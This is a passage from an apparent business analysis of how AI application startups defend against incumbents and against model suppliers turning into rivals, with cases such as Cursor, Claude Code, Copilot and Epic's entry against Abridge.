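An agent can export a customer's data, match the fields of one product to those of another, rewrite the connections to other systems and compare both products on last year's invoices. In the table above, using an agent cut the cost of moving data by 80% and the total cost by about a third. A rival can also eliminate the work by accepting the same requests as the original product, as Cloudflare did with Jev.

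Common connectors also make it easier for customers to leave. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to tools and data. A startup that supports it loses the advantage of the connection it worked to build to a customer's systems. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that logins, model selection and the user interface still differ between programs that use MCP, so switching still takes some effort.

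Connectors may also shift power to companies that make general assistants. If finance staff give their instructions to a general assistant, which then calls the invoice product, the assistant's maker decides which invoice product it calls and can substitute its own. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore warn specialist companies against giving up the screens where customers review and approve results.

An AI assistant's memory of its users is the newest thing that makes it hard for them to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who switch lose what the old assistant learned about them and must teach the new one their preferences, and that the loss can be emotional as well as practical. Users can reduce the loss by asking the old assistant to write out what it remembers and giving the text to the new one.

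How well memory survives a move seems to depend on its format. Many systems store memories as embeddings, lists of numbers that let a model find related text. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that one such system missed 40% of what it should have found after a move to a different type of embedding. Memories stored as a fixed network of facts carried over well. Keeping the full original history allowed a repair in only one of the two directions tested. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system designed to move between models. Its developers built up a memory with a small Qwen model and passed it to larger models from two other companies. Each model worked better with that memory than with no memory or a simple text search.

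Temporary storage creates a smaller obstacle. Model suppliers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the charges for sending the same 100,000-token history to a supplier that had cached it and to one that hadn't. The second supplier charged about 25 times as much, but still 44% less than the first charged without its cache, so the difference comes from losing the first supplier's discount. This discourages a company from switching in the middle of a long task but has little effect if it switches between tasks.

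Regulators can also lower switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer describe research by Viard on US toll-free numbers, which found that the largest company cut its prices substantially once customers could take their numbers to a competitor. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers move their data to another service. An assessor shouldn't count on a lead that depends on refusing to export customers' data.

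### What to measure

Retention by cohort (customers who joined at the same time) is most informative when the data covers periods before and after a rival's launch. Suppose twelve-month retention was 80% for cohorts that reached their twelfth month before the launch and 65% for those that reached it afterwards. The 15-point difference is a rough estimate of the rival's effect, provided that prices and the kind of customer didn't change at the same time. The assessor should also calculate retention by revenue, because large customers have the most to gain from leaving.

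Share of use gives an earlier warning. A customer that sent 950 of its 1,000 monthly invoices through the product in January and 600 in June still counts as retained, and may be paying the same subscription. But 400 of its invoices now go elsewhere, up from 50. The startup can see the 600 in its own records, but it usually has to ask the customer for the total.

Contracts can hide how many customers want to leave. Suppose 70 of a startup's 100 customers have contracts that run beyond the end of the year, and 5 of the remaining 30 leave. Overall retention is 95%, but only 83% of the customers who were free to leave stayed. The assessor should ask for the second figure and for the share of revenue up for renewal in the next 12 months.

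With a customer's consent, an engineer can measure migration time directly by exporting the customer's account and using a current coding agent to load it into a rival's product. The engineer notes the hours spent, the records lost and how long the new product takes to match the old one's error rate. *The Memory Wars* (2025) proposes using the last of these, time to equal performance, to measure lock-in. An outsider can run a smaller version of the test with a trial account, and should repeat it after each major release of coding agents.

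None of these figures covers customers who haven't chosen a product yet. The assessor should also find out how often buyers who consider both the startup and the rival choose the startup. In a market that doubles every year, that win rate will soon matter more than how hard it is for existing customers to leave.

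## Weighing a rival's distribution

A business that has never used an invoice product will choose from the ones it knows about. An incumbent that already sells it accounting software can put an invoice feature on a screen the staff open every day. The startup has to find the business, persuade someone to try the product, and get approved as a new supplier. The incumbent can therefore win many of these customers without the better product.

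### Who profits from an invention

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece explained why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he argues that the outcome depends largely on how easily others can copy the invention and on who holds the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to profit from it, such as a sales force, a brand or a service network. If a strong patent or a secret like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup makes copying hard, the inventor has time to build or hire what it lacks. The advantage passes to whoever already has the complementary assets when copying is easy.

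Only some of these assets give their owner power. Teece calls an asset generic if it serves many purposes, like the equipment used to make running shoes. An inventor can rent generic assets from many suppliers. A specialized asset is tied to the invention, like the special repair shops for Mazda's rotary engine. It takes time and money to build, and it is worth little if the invention fails. For an AI startup, cloud servers are generic, but a sales and support team that hospitals already trust is not.

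Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI, a maker of records and electronics, introduced in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complex than most hospital equipment, so customers needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI couldn't provide enough of either and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had good reputations for service, and could take EMI's machine apart to copy its essential features. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, but the company left the business within eight years of launching the scanner.

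Factors other than distribution and service also contributed. In 1977 the US government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as the rivals arrived. GE and Technicare also improved on the scanner where they could, so hospitals that bought from these better-connected sellers may not have been getting a worse machine.

Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while companies are still selling very different designs. They become decisive once one design wins and competition shifts to price. An inventor is more likely to end up with the winning design if prototypes are cheap and it works closely with customers. Coding agents make prototypes cheap, which helps a startup find the right design. But they also let a company with a large sales force offer the same product sooner once that design is clear.

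### When a platform's owner enters

An incumbent's distribution is most dangerous to companies that sell through it. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied what happened when Amazon began to sell products that outside sellers had introduced on its site. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products, in categories such as electronics and toys, that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon sold 4,852 of them, or 3%. It favored products with strong sales, good reviews and higher prices. It tended to avoid products that needed a lot of explaining. Each extra answer per month that sellers gave to customers' questions was associated with about 10% lower odds of Amazon selling the product.

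Zhu and Liu then paired each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it hadn't. Prices and customer ratings were about the same, but buyers paid $1.84 less for shipping on average when Amazon was the seller. The products Amazon had entered also had sales rankings 57% lower, and a lower ranking means more sales. Their original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product, and sellers that faced Amazon cut their whole range by 24.1% compared with those that didn't.

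Because Amazon sold the same goods as the outside sellers, a better product can't explain the increase in sales. Cheaper delivery probably explains part of it, and Amazon may also have displayed its own offers more prominently. But the comparison is observational, and Amazon may have picked products whose sales were about to rise anyway. Zhu and Liu calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to change the odds of entry by 30% to more than 100% to explain away their results.

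A study of apps on Google's Android phones seems to point the other way. On May 28, 2015, Google released Photos, a free app for storing and editing pictures, without announcing it beforehand. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, 2016) used the surprise as a natural experiment. They compared photography apps with similar apps in unaffected categories for three months before and after the launch, and read release notes to find updates that added features or content.

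In the published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which covers 6,620 apps, Google's entry raised the likelihood of a major update by 9.6%. The researchers attribute this to consumers' increased interest in photography apps, which brought developers new users and feedback. They found little sign that developers were updating just to keep up. The effect was stronger for larger developers with a wider range of apps, so a single-product startup probably benefits less.

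An update shows that a developer is still working on an app, but the app may be losing users. Another Android study, *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that the threat of Google's entry alone led developers to change what they built and how they earned money from it. Some may have moved into less lucrative areas.

The contrast with Amazon probably arises partly because someone who resells a toy cannot improve it, whereas the developer of a photography app can add an effect that Google Photos lacks. A startup that sells through a platform is in a better position if its customers want features that the platform's owner won't build for everybody.

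### What a default is worth

Google is the best-measured case of a company that benefits from both a strong product and privileged distribution in web search. It pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how much such positions matter. The experiment recruited 2,354 US desktop users, 96% of whom used Google for most searches, and a browser extension recorded their searches for about ten weeks.

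One group had to choose a default search engine. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing, which suggests that the effort of changing a setting wasn't keeping them on Google.

Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks and could then choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing afterwards. That is about 19% of the Google users offered $10, compared with 1.2% of those who only had to choose. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

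A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Two months later, Bing still had 46% of searches among those who accepted. When asked why they had kept it, 38% said they preferred Bing and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

Allcott and colleagues built a model from these results to estimate what would happen under different rules. Bing's share starts at 11%.

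| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points |
| Nobody faces switching costs, inattention or false beliefs about quality | Bing rises to 24% |
| Bing becomes the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points |
| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | Google loses 15 points |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | Very little change |

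In the model, the default is so powerful because 34% of users persistently ignore the setting. But with all frictions removed, Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead comes from people preferring it. In their 2025 version, Allcott and colleagues put the combined effect of beliefs and frictions at 15 points instead of 13.

Sharing Google's data had the smallest effect. Using Bing's records, the researchers estimated that access to this data would raise the share of Bing searches on which people click a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative because it relies on strong assumptions. The small gain is consistent with the flattening learning curves described in the usage-data section.

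The experiment drew its sample from an online survey panel and excluded phones, where changing a default may be harder. Search is also free, and a bad result wastes a few seconds, whereas a finance department will examine an invoice product more carefully. The experiment still suggests that a default helps mainly by keeping customers from finding out how good the alternative is. Getting people to use its product for two weeks may help a startup more than a comparison chart would.

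### How a bundle changes the price comparison

An incumbent can also bundle several products for one price. Suppose the startup's invoice product is worth $200 a month to a customer and costs $120, so the customer gains $80. The incumbent's weaker feature is worth $140. If the incumbent charges $100 for it, the customer gains only $40 and buys from the startup. If the incumbent includes it in the accounting software at no extra charge, the customer gains $140. The startup would then have to cut its price below $60, the difference in value between the two products.

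Bundling can raise an incumbent's revenue even when it has no rival. Suppose one customer values the accounting software at $300 and the invoice feature at $50, and another values them at $200 and $150. Sold separately, the two products bring in at most $550: $200 from each customer for the software and $150 from the second customer for the feature. Each customer would pay $350 for the bundle, for a total of $700.

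Older software cost almost nothing to run for one more user, but each use of an AI feature takes computing power. If each active customer costs the incumbent $15 a month in model fees, 100,000 active customers cost it $1.5 million a month. That gives incumbents a reason to charge separately for the feature or limit its use, which gives the startup back some of its price advantage.

Competition authorities can restrict bundles, but usually slowly. Slack, the workplace messaging service, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was including Teams, a rival product, in its Office suites. Microsoft's commitments to offer the suites without Teams at a lower price became binding in September 2025.

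### Who controls access to the customer's data

Many AI products are useful only if they can read records that a customer keeps in another company's software. That company can limit access to the records, and a better model would not make up for the lost access.

In May 2025, Slack, by then owned by Salesforce, limited many outside commercial apps to one request a minute for reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app needs about 46 days to read a million messages, compared with roughly 20 minutes under the earlier limits. Slack exempted apps approved for its marketplace and apps that customers built for themselves, but it also changed its terms to forbid copying messages in bulk and using the data to train large language models.

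The restrictions hurt companies such as Glean, which sells a search tool that covers all of a customer's workplace software. Glean's customers still owned their messages, but they couldn't freely hand them to Glean. Slack instead offered outside apps a search interface, which let them look up messages but not build their own full index. Slack meanwhile sold its own AI search.

An assessor should list every outside system the startup's product reads from or writes to, then check who owns each one, whether that owner sells a competing product, and how much notice it must give before changing the terms. If the invoice startup gets data for 70% of its customers through the incumbent's accounting system, the incumbent can damage the startup's product for those customers without improving its own.

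### Copilot, Gemini and Epic

Few companies have better distribution to offices than Microsoft. It sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs, as an addition to the Microsoft 365 suite. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's products, reported in July that Copilot had 30 million paid business seats, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. That was about 7% of the more than 450 million paid seats for Microsoft 365. Many customers were getting 20% to 40% off Copilot's list price of $30 a month. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also gave the 30 million figure (ABC News, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, 2026).

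By October the wider base had reached 470 million seats (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Microsoft did not update the Copilot figure, but said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Millions of people now have seats under E7, a new license that bundles Copilot with security and other products. As E7 spreads, paid seats will become a weaker sign of demand for Copilot, because some customers will buy the license for the other products.

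The 7% can be read as a weak result or a strong one. Nearly three years after Copilot's launch in November 2023, over 90% of the people Microsoft could reach most easily had not bought it. Yet even at 40% off, 30 million seats would bring in about $6.5 billion a year, more than almost any startup earns. Choosing between these readings requires a missing figure, the number of the 450 million who had paid for any AI assistant. If 15% had, Microsoft would hold almost half of that market.

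Microsoft also charges for AI. According to Millward, from December 1 it turned on usage-based charges by default for qualifying services under small-business Copilot licenses, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user a month that customers can adjust or set to zero.

Google's Gemini assistant competes with ChatGPT for a much larger audience, and Google can promote it through Android, Search, Gmail and Chrome. Google's own estimates, shown in the US search case, put Gemini at 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and ChatGPT at about 600 million. Gemini had 35 million daily users and ChatGPT had 160 million, so about one in ten of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with more than one in four of ChatGPT's. Google's reach had brought people in to try Gemini, but they came back less often than ChatGPT's users did.

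Gemini then grew quickly. By February 2026 Google reported more than 750 million monthly users, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than those numbers suggest. Distribution alone doesn't explain Gemini's growth. Its monthly users rose from 450 million to 650 million between July and October 2025, when its new image editor, Nano Banana, became very popular. Google already had the distribution before then, so the better product probably explains the increase.

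The third case is closer to that of a typical application company. Epic sells the records system that many large US hospitals use, and about 42% of the country's acute-care hospitals used it at the end of 2024. Abridge is a startup whose AI listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. Doctors want the note to appear in the patient's record, so Abridge and similar startups have to work inside Epic in those hospitals. Abridge joined Epic's partner program in 2023, and investors valued it at $5.3 billion in June 2025.

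Two months later Epic announced its own note-taking tool, built with Microsoft's speech technology, for release in early 2026. Teece had warned that a partner that supplies the complementary assets may learn to make the product and then compete with the inventor from a better position. Epic can offer hospitals one contract, no extra integration work and a tool that already has the patient's history. Abridge's valuation came before the announcement, so it doesn't show whether hospitals will stay with Abridge.

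Epic has less freedom than Slack to cut off outsiders, because US law prohibits makers of certified health records systems from blocking the exchange of patients' data without good reason. It can still make its own tool easier to find and cheaper. The number to watch is how many Epic hospitals renew with Abridge when their current contracts end. A hospital can also measure the difference in quality directly by counting doctors' corrections to each tool's drafts.

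### Do incumbents have any handicaps left?

The software entrepreneur Jason Cohen argued in Smart Bear's *AI startups require new strategies* (2024) that AI deprives startups of the advantages they had in earlier technology shifts. Makers of large, rich-sounding radios ignored the first transistor radios, which were cheap and portable but sounded bad, and the new radios improved until they took over the market. With AI, he writes, incumbents are spending heavily from the start. They can rent the same models as any startup, they have customer data and money, and many of the best engineers are happy to work for them.

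Cohen quotes the investor Alex Rampell, who describes the usual race as "whether the startup gets distribution before the incumbent gets innovation". In AI, Cohen says, incumbents already have the innovation. He also argues that AI startups are entering existing markets rather than a huge new "AI market". A company selling an AI chatbot for customer service is in the market for customer-service chatbots, where established companies already have the buyers.

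The cases support much of this. Microsoft, Google and Epic all took AI seriously, and Epic could enter with another company's speech technology. Cohen's claim about data needs qualifying. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Kartik Hosanagar thinks an incumbent's large dataset is an asset only if it keeps generating feedback that improves the product. On that view, an archive of old medical notes is less useful than a steady flow of doctors' corrections, which Epic can now collect, as Abridge already does.

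Cohen underrates the difference between having the technology and selling a product that people want. Google had leading researchers, money and billions of users in 2022, yet OpenAI released the assistant that people adopted. ChatGPT shows that an incumbent can have everything on his list and still start late, though it doesn't refute him, because he makes an exception for companies that compete directly with OpenAI. Incumbents also have revenue to protect, such as per-seat fees or, in Google's case, search advertising.

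Startups can also rely on another company's distribution, as TypeSafe did when Jev spread through Vercel's gateway. That worked while Vercel had reason to welcome it. Abridge had the same kind of access to Epic's hospitals until Epic built its own tool.

### When distribution beat a better product

Distribution has the strongest effect when customers don't have to decide anything. In the search model, making Bing the default everywhere would move 39% of the market to it but leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many users strongly prefer Google. Amazon's gains also came without a better product. In both cases the choice involved little money, and the favored option was already in front of the customer.

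Distribution has less effect on people who already know the alternative. Microsoft makes Bing the default in the browser that comes with Windows, but most people know Google, and Bing had only 11% of searches in Allcott and colleagues' baseline. Gemini's users had probably heard of ChatGPT before Google offered them Gemini. An extra charge also weakens distribution, because customers must then decide whether the product is worth having, as Copilot's customers do.

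EMI falls between these cases. Its customers thought hard before buying, but they were partly buying service, and GE was better at it. A startup may believe it has the better product because its model makes fewer errors, while its customers also consider training, support and whether the supplier will still exist in five years.

### Estimating a rival's reach

A rough estimate of the customers a rival can win through distribution alone is

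target customers × share the rival already bills × share of those who try the feature × share of those who keep it

The share of target customers that the rival already bills is a better starting point than the share that has heard of it. An existing supplier has a contract, a payment arrangement and usually a security approval, which took the new startup 13 weeks in the earlier example. The assessor can ask a sample of target customers which companies invoice them for related software. The startup's records may also help, since they show which accounting systems its customers have connected.

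The share who try the feature depends mostly on how the rival offers it. The table uses invented figures for a market of 10,000 businesses, where the incumbent bills 4,000 of them.

| How the incumbent offers the invoice feature | Share who try it | Share of those who keep it | Customers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid addition | 10% | 60% | 240 |
| Free, but the customer must turn it on | 30% | 50% | 600 |
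| Free and on by default | 90% | 30% | 1,080 |

People who choose to turn on a feature are more interested in it, so a larger share of them keep it. Turning it on by default still wins more customers, because many more people try it. An assessor should therefore work out the estimate for both the rival's current offer and the most aggressive one it could afford, including the cost of running the model.

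Copilot's 7% is a useful check on optimistic assumptions about paid add-ons, but its seats rose by half in one quarter, so an estimate a few months old may be too low. Daily or weekly use is a better measure than seats when the rival publishes it. For a bundled feature, the assessor can ask 50 of the rival's customers whether they used it last week and for what. Some will use the bundled feature for simple invoices and the startup's product for the rest. This multi-homing may later give them a reason to pay the startup less.

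Once the rival's feature is on sale, the startup's renewals are the best evidence of how much the rival's distribution matters. Suppose the renewal rate is 90% among customers that buy nothing from the rival and 78% among those that do buy from it. If the two groups renewed at the same rate before the launch, the rival's distribution has probably lowered the renewal rate among shared customers by about 12 percentage points.

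## Judging the risk that the model supplier becomes a rival

The startup Jasper sold marketing copy written by OpenAI's GPT-3 model, with templates that made the model easy to use. OpenAI undercut that business in November 2022 by releasing ChatGPT, which wrote similar copy for free. Jasper laid off staff in July 2023, replaced its chief executive that September, and turned toward the marketing departments of large companies.

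OpenAI hadn't set out to take Jasper's customers. By 2026 the labs were deliberately entering their customers' markets, first with tools for programmers and then with tools for lawyers, while startups in those markets kept buying the labs' models.

### What a supplier can do that other rivals can't

A lab that supplies a startup's model can tell when the product is selling, because it knows how many tokens each account buys and how fast that number is growing. An ordinary rival learns this from the news or from its own lost sales. The lab can also see how an account's usage changes, as when Anthropic noticed MiniMax shifting its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Labs commonly promise business customers not to train models on their data, but they still know how much each customer spends. Amazon had similar information about its outside sellers and tended to enter the product lines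 that sold well.

The lab also sets the price of the model the startup depends on. Its own product team can spend months designing for a new model before the startup gets access, and sometimes the startup never does. OpenAI decided in August 2026 not to provide its next model, Astra, to the code editor Cursor.

A lab can stop selling to a startup altogether, and access can also end for reasons unrelated to competition. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, reports that the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing them worldwide. Any startup that had built a product on them had to find another model.

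### How a lab can squeeze a startup's price

A supplier squeezes a customer when it charges so much for an input, or so little for its own finished product, that the customer can't compete at a profit. AI labs can do this without intending to, because they charge developers by the token and sell subscriptions at a flat price. *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for developers. Anthropic's individual subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month and include a usage allowance.

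Suppose a lab sells a coding agent for $100 a month. A startup sells a similar agent at the same price, runs it on the lab's model and pays list price for the tokens. Running the model costs the lab 30% of list price. Each company has equal numbers of light, medium and heavy users. These figures are invented and leave out staff and other costs.

| Type of user | Tokens used, at list price | Lab's cost of running them | Lab's profit | Startup's profit |
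|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $40 | $12 | $88 | $60 |
| Medium | $150 | $45 | $55 | −$50 |
| Heavy | $500 | $150 | −$50 | −$400 |
| Average | $230 | $69 | $31 | −$130 |

The startup loses $130 a month on the average customer, while the lab earns $31. To break even at this price, the startup would need a discount of about 57% on its tokens.

The startup could charge for usage instead, at 10% above list price. Light users would pay $44 and save money by choosing the startup. Medium and heavy users would have to pay $165 and $550, so they would choose the lab. The lab's average profit would then fall to $2.50 per customer, giving it a reason to limit usage or charge for it, which would ease the pressure on the startup. Anthropic has already moved toward usage-based pricing, which The Information reports has sharply raised its customers' costs.

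The startup could also send routine work to a cheaper model. If 80% of its tokens went to a model at one-eighth of the price, its average cost would fall from $230 to $69, the same as the lab's. This works only if customers get equally good results.

Squeezing the startup can also cost the lab money. When the startup's average customer uses $230 of tokens at list price, the lab earns a margin of $161, compared with $31 if the same customer subscribes directly to the lab. If the startup could charge enough to cover those tokens, the lab would earn more by remaining a supplier. Entering the market makes more sense if few customers would pay that much, or if the lab expects the startup to move its purchases to another lab.

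The law gives a startup some protection in Europe but little in the United States. In cases against Deutsche Telekom (2010) and TeliaSonera (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may break competition law if the gap between its wholesale and retail prices would make an equally efficient competitor lose money. One test is whether the supplier's own retail business would survive if it had to pay the wholesale price. The lab in the example would fail, since it would lose the same $130 per customer as the startup. But a competition authority would first have to show that the lab is dominant, which is difficult while several labs sell comparable models. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected price-squeeze claims against a supplier that has no antitrust duty to sell to its rival and doesn't set its retail prices below cost.

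### Copilot's early lead and Cursor's rise

Coding tools are the best-documented case of labs competing with their own customers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced GitHub Copilot in 2021. The tool, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an OpenAI model to suggest the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts GitHub Copilot's annualized revenue at $400 million in November 2024.

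In 2023 the startup Anysphere released Cursor, a whole editor built around AI instead of suggestions added to an existing one. It later trained its own suggestion model on users' reactions. Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in about 12 months, although Microsoft had far better distribution to programmers. Windsurf, a similar editor, followed quickly and reached $82 million by July 2025.

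Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. GitHub could buy the same models, so Cursor's early lead over Copilot came from its product.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 as a tool for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the changes for review. Anthropic offered programmers a way to spend less time in an editor, rather than a copy of Cursor's editor. Asplund credits Claude Code's success to its combination with Opus 4.5, a stronger model that Anthropic released in November 2025.

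OpenAI, in contrast, released Codex CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, in April 2025, only two months after Anthropic launched Claude Code. It released a cloud version in May.

The table gives annualized revenue in billions of dollars. Most of the Cursor and Codex figures come from Asplund and The Decoder. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion within six months of its full public launch in mid-2025. Claude Code's figures from April onward come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), and the August figure is an outside estimate by the data company TickerTrends.

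| Date | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0.4 | 0.065 | Not launched | Not launched |
| April 2025 | – | 0.2 | – | – |
| End of 2025 | – | 1.2 | At least 1 | – |
| January–February 2026 | – | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| End of April 2026 | – | 3 | Over 10 | – |
| June 2026 | – | 4 | Over 14 | – |
| August 10, 2026 | – | – | 15.1 | – |

Microsoft usually publishes subscriber numbers for GitHub Copilot instead of revenue. It reported 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026. At $10 a month, the price of the cheapest paid plan, they would bring in about $560 million a year.

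Cursor's revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2026, while Claude Code's grew more than fivefold between February and June. Cursor's share of the two products' combined revenue fell from 44% in February to 22% in June because the market grew faster than Cursor did. Even these shares overstate Cursor's position, since it had to pay much of its revenue to the labs in token fees.

The latest market shares also support this. Companies spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two suppliers took 70% of it, one of them more than half (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). The leader is almost certainly Anthropic, since PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code at 54% of enterprise coding in June. Cursor, Copilot and everyone else would then have shared about $10 billion. The $34 billion probably includes more than subscriptions to coding tools,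 because Claude Code is unlikely to have earned half of it, $17 billion, in a year when its annualized revenue was only $2.5 billion in February.

Claude Code soon had a strong rival. In the four weeks to August 10, Claude Code grew 5.2% while Codex grew 20.8%, according to 凤凰网's article. OpenAI then announced that Codex had passed 20 million weekly users. That number may include people who don't write code, because OpenAI's total for all its coding and office agents was about the same. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) points out that OpenAI had merged Codex into ChatGPT, giving it access to ChatGPT's users. A lab can therefore lose a lead in applications much as a startup can, but it has its own model, so a rival lab can't cut off its access.

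### Cursor's own models and the sale to SpaceX

Asplund reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency in response to Claude Code and gave priority to training its own model. One of its models, Composer 2.5, is adapted from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone download. A supplier can't take back a model that a customer has already downloaded, and the customer can run it on any computers it likes, so Cursor gained control over its costs and its access to the model. It still depended on Moonshot, or another developer that shares its weights, to release a better model to build its next version on.

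Cursor also needed more computing power. In April 2026 it agreed to train models with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged in February with xAI, the developer of Grok. The agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX exercised that right in June, days after going public, and completed the all-stock purchase on August 14. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had already released Grok 4.5 in July, and Grok 4.6 came out on August 12.

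SpaceX doesn't publish separate results for Cursor, so outsiders can't tell from its accounts whether Cursor kept growing. SpaceX's AI division, which also leases computing power to Anthropic and Google, earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). If Cursor was still earning $4 billion a year, the 48 days after the purchase would account for about $0.5 billion of that $5 billion increase.

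### Losing access to a model

Two coding tools lost access to a lab's models, and each time the reason was the identity of the startup's buyer.

In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press was then reporting that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity through other providers or ask customers to use their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

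Cursor had more time, with 76 days' notice. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after its sale to SpaceX closed, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a clause that let OpenAI cancel the contract after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was ending supply because it did not trust Musk's companies. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

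Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, according to *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (Hart, 2026). That suggests most of Cursor's customers could carry on as before. But Truell had good reason to play down the loss, and the share of traffic can understate it. If 10% of customers chose Cursor partly because it offered OpenAI's models, losing the models could put all of those customers at risk, even though the models handled only 5% of traffic.

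European rules would not have helped. The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but it doesn't protect them when the provider ends the service (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

These cases matter to investors who expect to sell a startup to a lab. The startup may be valuable partly because it offers every lab's models, and the sale can end that, so the buyer may not get what the startup's customers were paying for.

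### Did Cursor's position hold its value?

Cursor's sale can be read as proof that its lead was valuable. Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, around when Claude Code was overtaking it, and SpaceX paid twice that. According to The Decoder, more than 3,000 customers were each paying Cursor at least $100,000 a year. SpaceX had plenty of chips but few business customers for its AI, and according to Asplund, it also wanted Cursor's records of how programmers edit and accept code. If coding agents could have reproduced all of this cheaply, SpaceX would have had little reason to pay 15 times annualized revenue.

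The sale can also be read as a retreat. Asplund estimates Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, so serving $4 billion of annual revenue cost about $4.8 billion before most salaries and research. Some of that money went to the labs whose products were taking market share from Cursor. The Decoder thinks that competition from those suppliers probably made a rich owner more attractive. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, doesn't name Cursor but describes the general pattern, in which a company with an undifferentiated product has to spend more for every dollar of revenue. He calls this "low-calorie growth". He runs Kalepa, an AI company for insurers, and argues that companies with unusual data, like his, will survive.

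The two accounts are compatible. Cursor's customers and data were worth much more to an owner that could run its models cheaply than to a company that had to buy tokens from its competitors. Like EMI with its CT scanner, Cursor lacked a complementary asset, which was computing power. Its founders and investors took their share of the profit in SpaceX stock.

The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* questions the price. Some large companies have begun using open-source "harnesses", programs that manage coding agents and send each task to the cheapest suitable model, and some claim to have cut costs by 97%. If companies can get that software for free, Cursor's product is worth less than SpaceX paid. But owning the chips is an advantage if companies compete on the cost of each task. Cursor's prices and renewals over the next year should show whether the free software or the chips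 matter more.

Cursor's case suggests that a startup with strong product-market fit, fast growth and a good product can still lose the lead to its supplier within a year, because a new model makes a different kind of product possible and the supplier has that model first. The case can't show how Cursor would have done if Anthropic had stayed out. Cursor might have kept most of the market, or OpenAI might have built the first successful terminal agent.

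### Individual developers and large companies

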